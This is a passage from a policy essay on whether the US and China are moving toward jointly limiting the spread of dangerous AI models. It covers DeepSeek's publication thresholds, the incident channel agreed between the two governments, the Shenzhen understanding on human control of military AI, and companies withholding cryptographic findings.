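| 80 or more | It may not publish without documented evidence that the model is safely below the company's red lines |

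If a competitor then publishes a model that scores 75, DeepSeek may publish its own 70-point model without the extra steps, although the model is just as dangerous as before. This is reasonable for a single company, since anybody can already download the stronger model. But if every developer followed the same rule, the least cautious one would set the standard for all.

DeepSeek may also have a commercial motive, since a company with one of the world's best models could earn more by selling access than by giving the weights away. It says it is still committed to open weights. In May, Chinese legal experts had discussed a similar arrangement, with a simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and a ban on public release or foreign use for the most sensitive models. The official journal of China's Supreme People's Court published a summary. This suggests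 that a government rule of this kind would not surprise Chinese companies, though it doesn't prove that officials told DeepSeek what to write.

A Chinese law with a fixed ceiling on hacking ability would be much better evidence of a shift than one company's policy. The law would deprive Beijing of some of the benefits Webster describes and give Washington a specific limit to match.

### Talks about communication, with one limit

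On 20 September Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a system for warning each other about AI incidents that affect national security. Trump and Xi accepted the idea when they met in Washington later that week. They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named for the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, with the next exchange by November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, but says the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

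Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody explained which incidents would be serious enough for the incident channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. If a criminal group stole the weights of an American model, Washington might want Beijing's help in finding the thieves but also fear that Beijing would find them first and keep the weights. An incident channel is most useful for joint denial if the two governments have agreed in advance how to handle such cases.

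The political scientist Erica Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes these agreements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, so that an accident or misunderstanding is less likely to become a conflict. She does not consider them arms control, because they would not restrain either country's AI work or change the balance between the two, and they include no enforcement or verification.

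Her judgement fits what Bessent promised. In his speech of 10 November, he said that the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. He added that "we should harbor no illusions" about the countries' differences, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Sharing a testing method may make a Chinese model safer, but it doesn't oblige anyone to withhold a model that fails the test.

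Some experts want the talks to go further. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who would seek constraints on China's AI development in return for "modest constraints" on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo hopes for agreed red lines on matters such as AI-enabled hacking, model theft and use by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander think both men expect too much. They want technical experts to compare methods without bargaining, and they advise Washington not to press China about open models in the talks, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry.

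That advice may well keep the talks alive, but it leaves out the restriction that would do most to keep models from non-state actors. Bessent had seemed willing to raise the subject. Before the September talks, he told Axios that he expected the talks to cover "both open and closed weight models" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*).

Confidence-building can come before limits. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, five years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the hotline did not cause the treaty, and the two governments kept it through long periods when they agreed on little else. A channel between Washington and Beijing is therefore weak evidence about whether limits will follow.

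The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November came closer to setting a limit. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The Russian-language account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), gives Xi's position in more general terms. He called on both countries to prevent AI risks and keep AI always under human control.

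If Bessent's account is right, this is mutual restraint, because it applies to both armed forces. But it limits how they use AI and not what they may build, neither side can check whether the other complies, and the word "major" is open to interpretation. It also has little to do with diffusion, because it addresses the danger that a machine might start or widen a war between the two powers, which would be just as serious if nobody else had AI.

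The understanding may also have required neither side to give up much. In 2024 President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander say that neither made this conditional on the other's acceptance, since each thought it a good idea anyway. The same may be true of the Shenzhen understanding. The Obama–Xi pledge on commercial theft was similar in that the United States said it already complied.

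Trump's remarks suggest that he does not want a broader limit. He told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). In September, Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) had already contrasted the quiet talks with Trump's public rejection of guardrails.

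Both governments have also rejected a general slowdown, so the signal for frontier development is clearly negative. Curi and Caputo report that the administration "flatly rejected" requests from the AI industry to slow development, and that China's foreign ministry answered similar American calls by warning against "fear-mongering".

### What has the leading power withheld?

American AI companies have held back more than their government has. In April, Anthropic gave up some income and publicity by not releasing Mythos to the public. In June, Washington barred the export of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, partly because it feared that foreign military intelligence services would misuse them. It later lifted the controls on Fable, after Anthropic added new safeguards. As of July, approved American users could still use Mythos 5, so the government was denying the model to others without giving it up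 itself.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to finish switching to those standards in the first half of 2027.

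Neither company has an obvious commercial reason to keep the discovery secret, since publishing it would have brought prestige. The most likely motive is fear of what other people would do with the methods, so this is the best example so far of an AI capability that its owners withheld because it might spread. It also resembles the buffer that Toner recommends, because the secrecy gives people time to replace the weak cryptography. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that three days earlier the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their own switch.

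The secrecy may not last long. If two companies found weaknesses separately, a third could too, perhaps in China. The US government has not given anything up. It has long wanted to read foreign codes, and if it has the methods, it can practice a traditional form of denial by using them for as long as other countries keep the old cryptography.

Washington's disclosures to Beijing would be more informative. Chinese banks and companies presumably use some of the same cryptography, so if the United States gave China an early and detailed warning through the new incident channel, it would be giving up a chance to spy in order to protect both countries from third parties. The United States briefed Britain, whose cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but it gave up much less by doing so because Britain is a close ally.

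### The armed forces and the inspectors

Neither government's armed forces show any sign of losing interest in AI. Lonergan lists its uses in gathering intelligence, recommending targets, commanding troops and running drones, and cites recent fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East as evidence of AI's military value. China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development". Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". In 1969, by comparison, Fort Detrick could hardly interest the armed services in its weapons.

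The Shenzhen understanding doesn't change this, because an officer can accept that a human must approve an attack and still want the best available AI to plan it. A narrower change would be a stronger signal, such as commanders saying that they have no use for models that can design pathogens. They would give up little by saying so, because the United States has already renounced biological weapons.

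There is no sign yet of a shift on inspection. Bessent wants to exchange testing practices, which would let Beijing learn how Americans examine a model but would not let Chinese officials examine one. Opening an American data centre to foreign inspectors would be a far larger step. An easier start would be for each country to test a published model from the other and compare results, since this would reveal nothing that the public could not already download. It would also show whether the two governments could agree on which models are dangerous, as they would have to before limiting publication.

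### What would count against a coming shift?

The best evidence against a shift would be a US response to a serious attack that focused only on competing with China. If criminals or terrorists used a cheap model to shut down a power grid, and Washington responded only by tightening chip controls on China or racing faster, it would be hard to argue that fear of third parties was changing its policy. That response would suggest that the United States values its lead more than it fears the spread of AI. Iraq's use of gas, by contrast, led the United States to expand its own controls and eventually to accept a ban that applied to itself.

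Several less dramatic observations would also count against it:

- Beijing allows a company to publish a model that matches the best American ones at hacking.
- Washington promotes powerful American open-weight models in order to take customers from Chinese ones.
- Either government suspends the incident channel during a dispute over chips or Taiwan.
- China catches up, and American officials lose interest in the talks.
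- Attacks with open models turn out to do little damage because defenders have used AI to repair their systems.

The last of these would be good news, since it would remove much of the need for restraint. The rest would suggest that each government still sees the spread of AI mainly as a way to gain on the other.

Some evidence of this kind already exists. American policy encourages open models, Bessent calls the American lead the best defence, and the November chip rules came out three days before a summit. As of 5 December, the evidence suggests that a limited form of joint denial is possible but has barely begun, and there is no sign of a halt to frontier development.

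But public signals can lag behind private ones. The Gilpatric Committee made its case in secret, and Nixon's review of germ weapons took only about six months. If officials in Washington or Beijing were changing their minds now, outsiders might not find out until the decision was nearly made. A lack of public signals is therefore weaker evidence against a shift than an action that points away from one.

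Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Patrick (2026) reported in July, in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, that people familiar with the plans already saw the summit mainly as a setting for that meeting. Tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce will probably take up much of the time. In Shenzhen the two governments agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). It would be a modest advance if that plan defined "minimum guardrails" or listed the incidents that each side must report. A shared rule on publishing the weights of the most dangerous models would be the first clear sign of joint denial.
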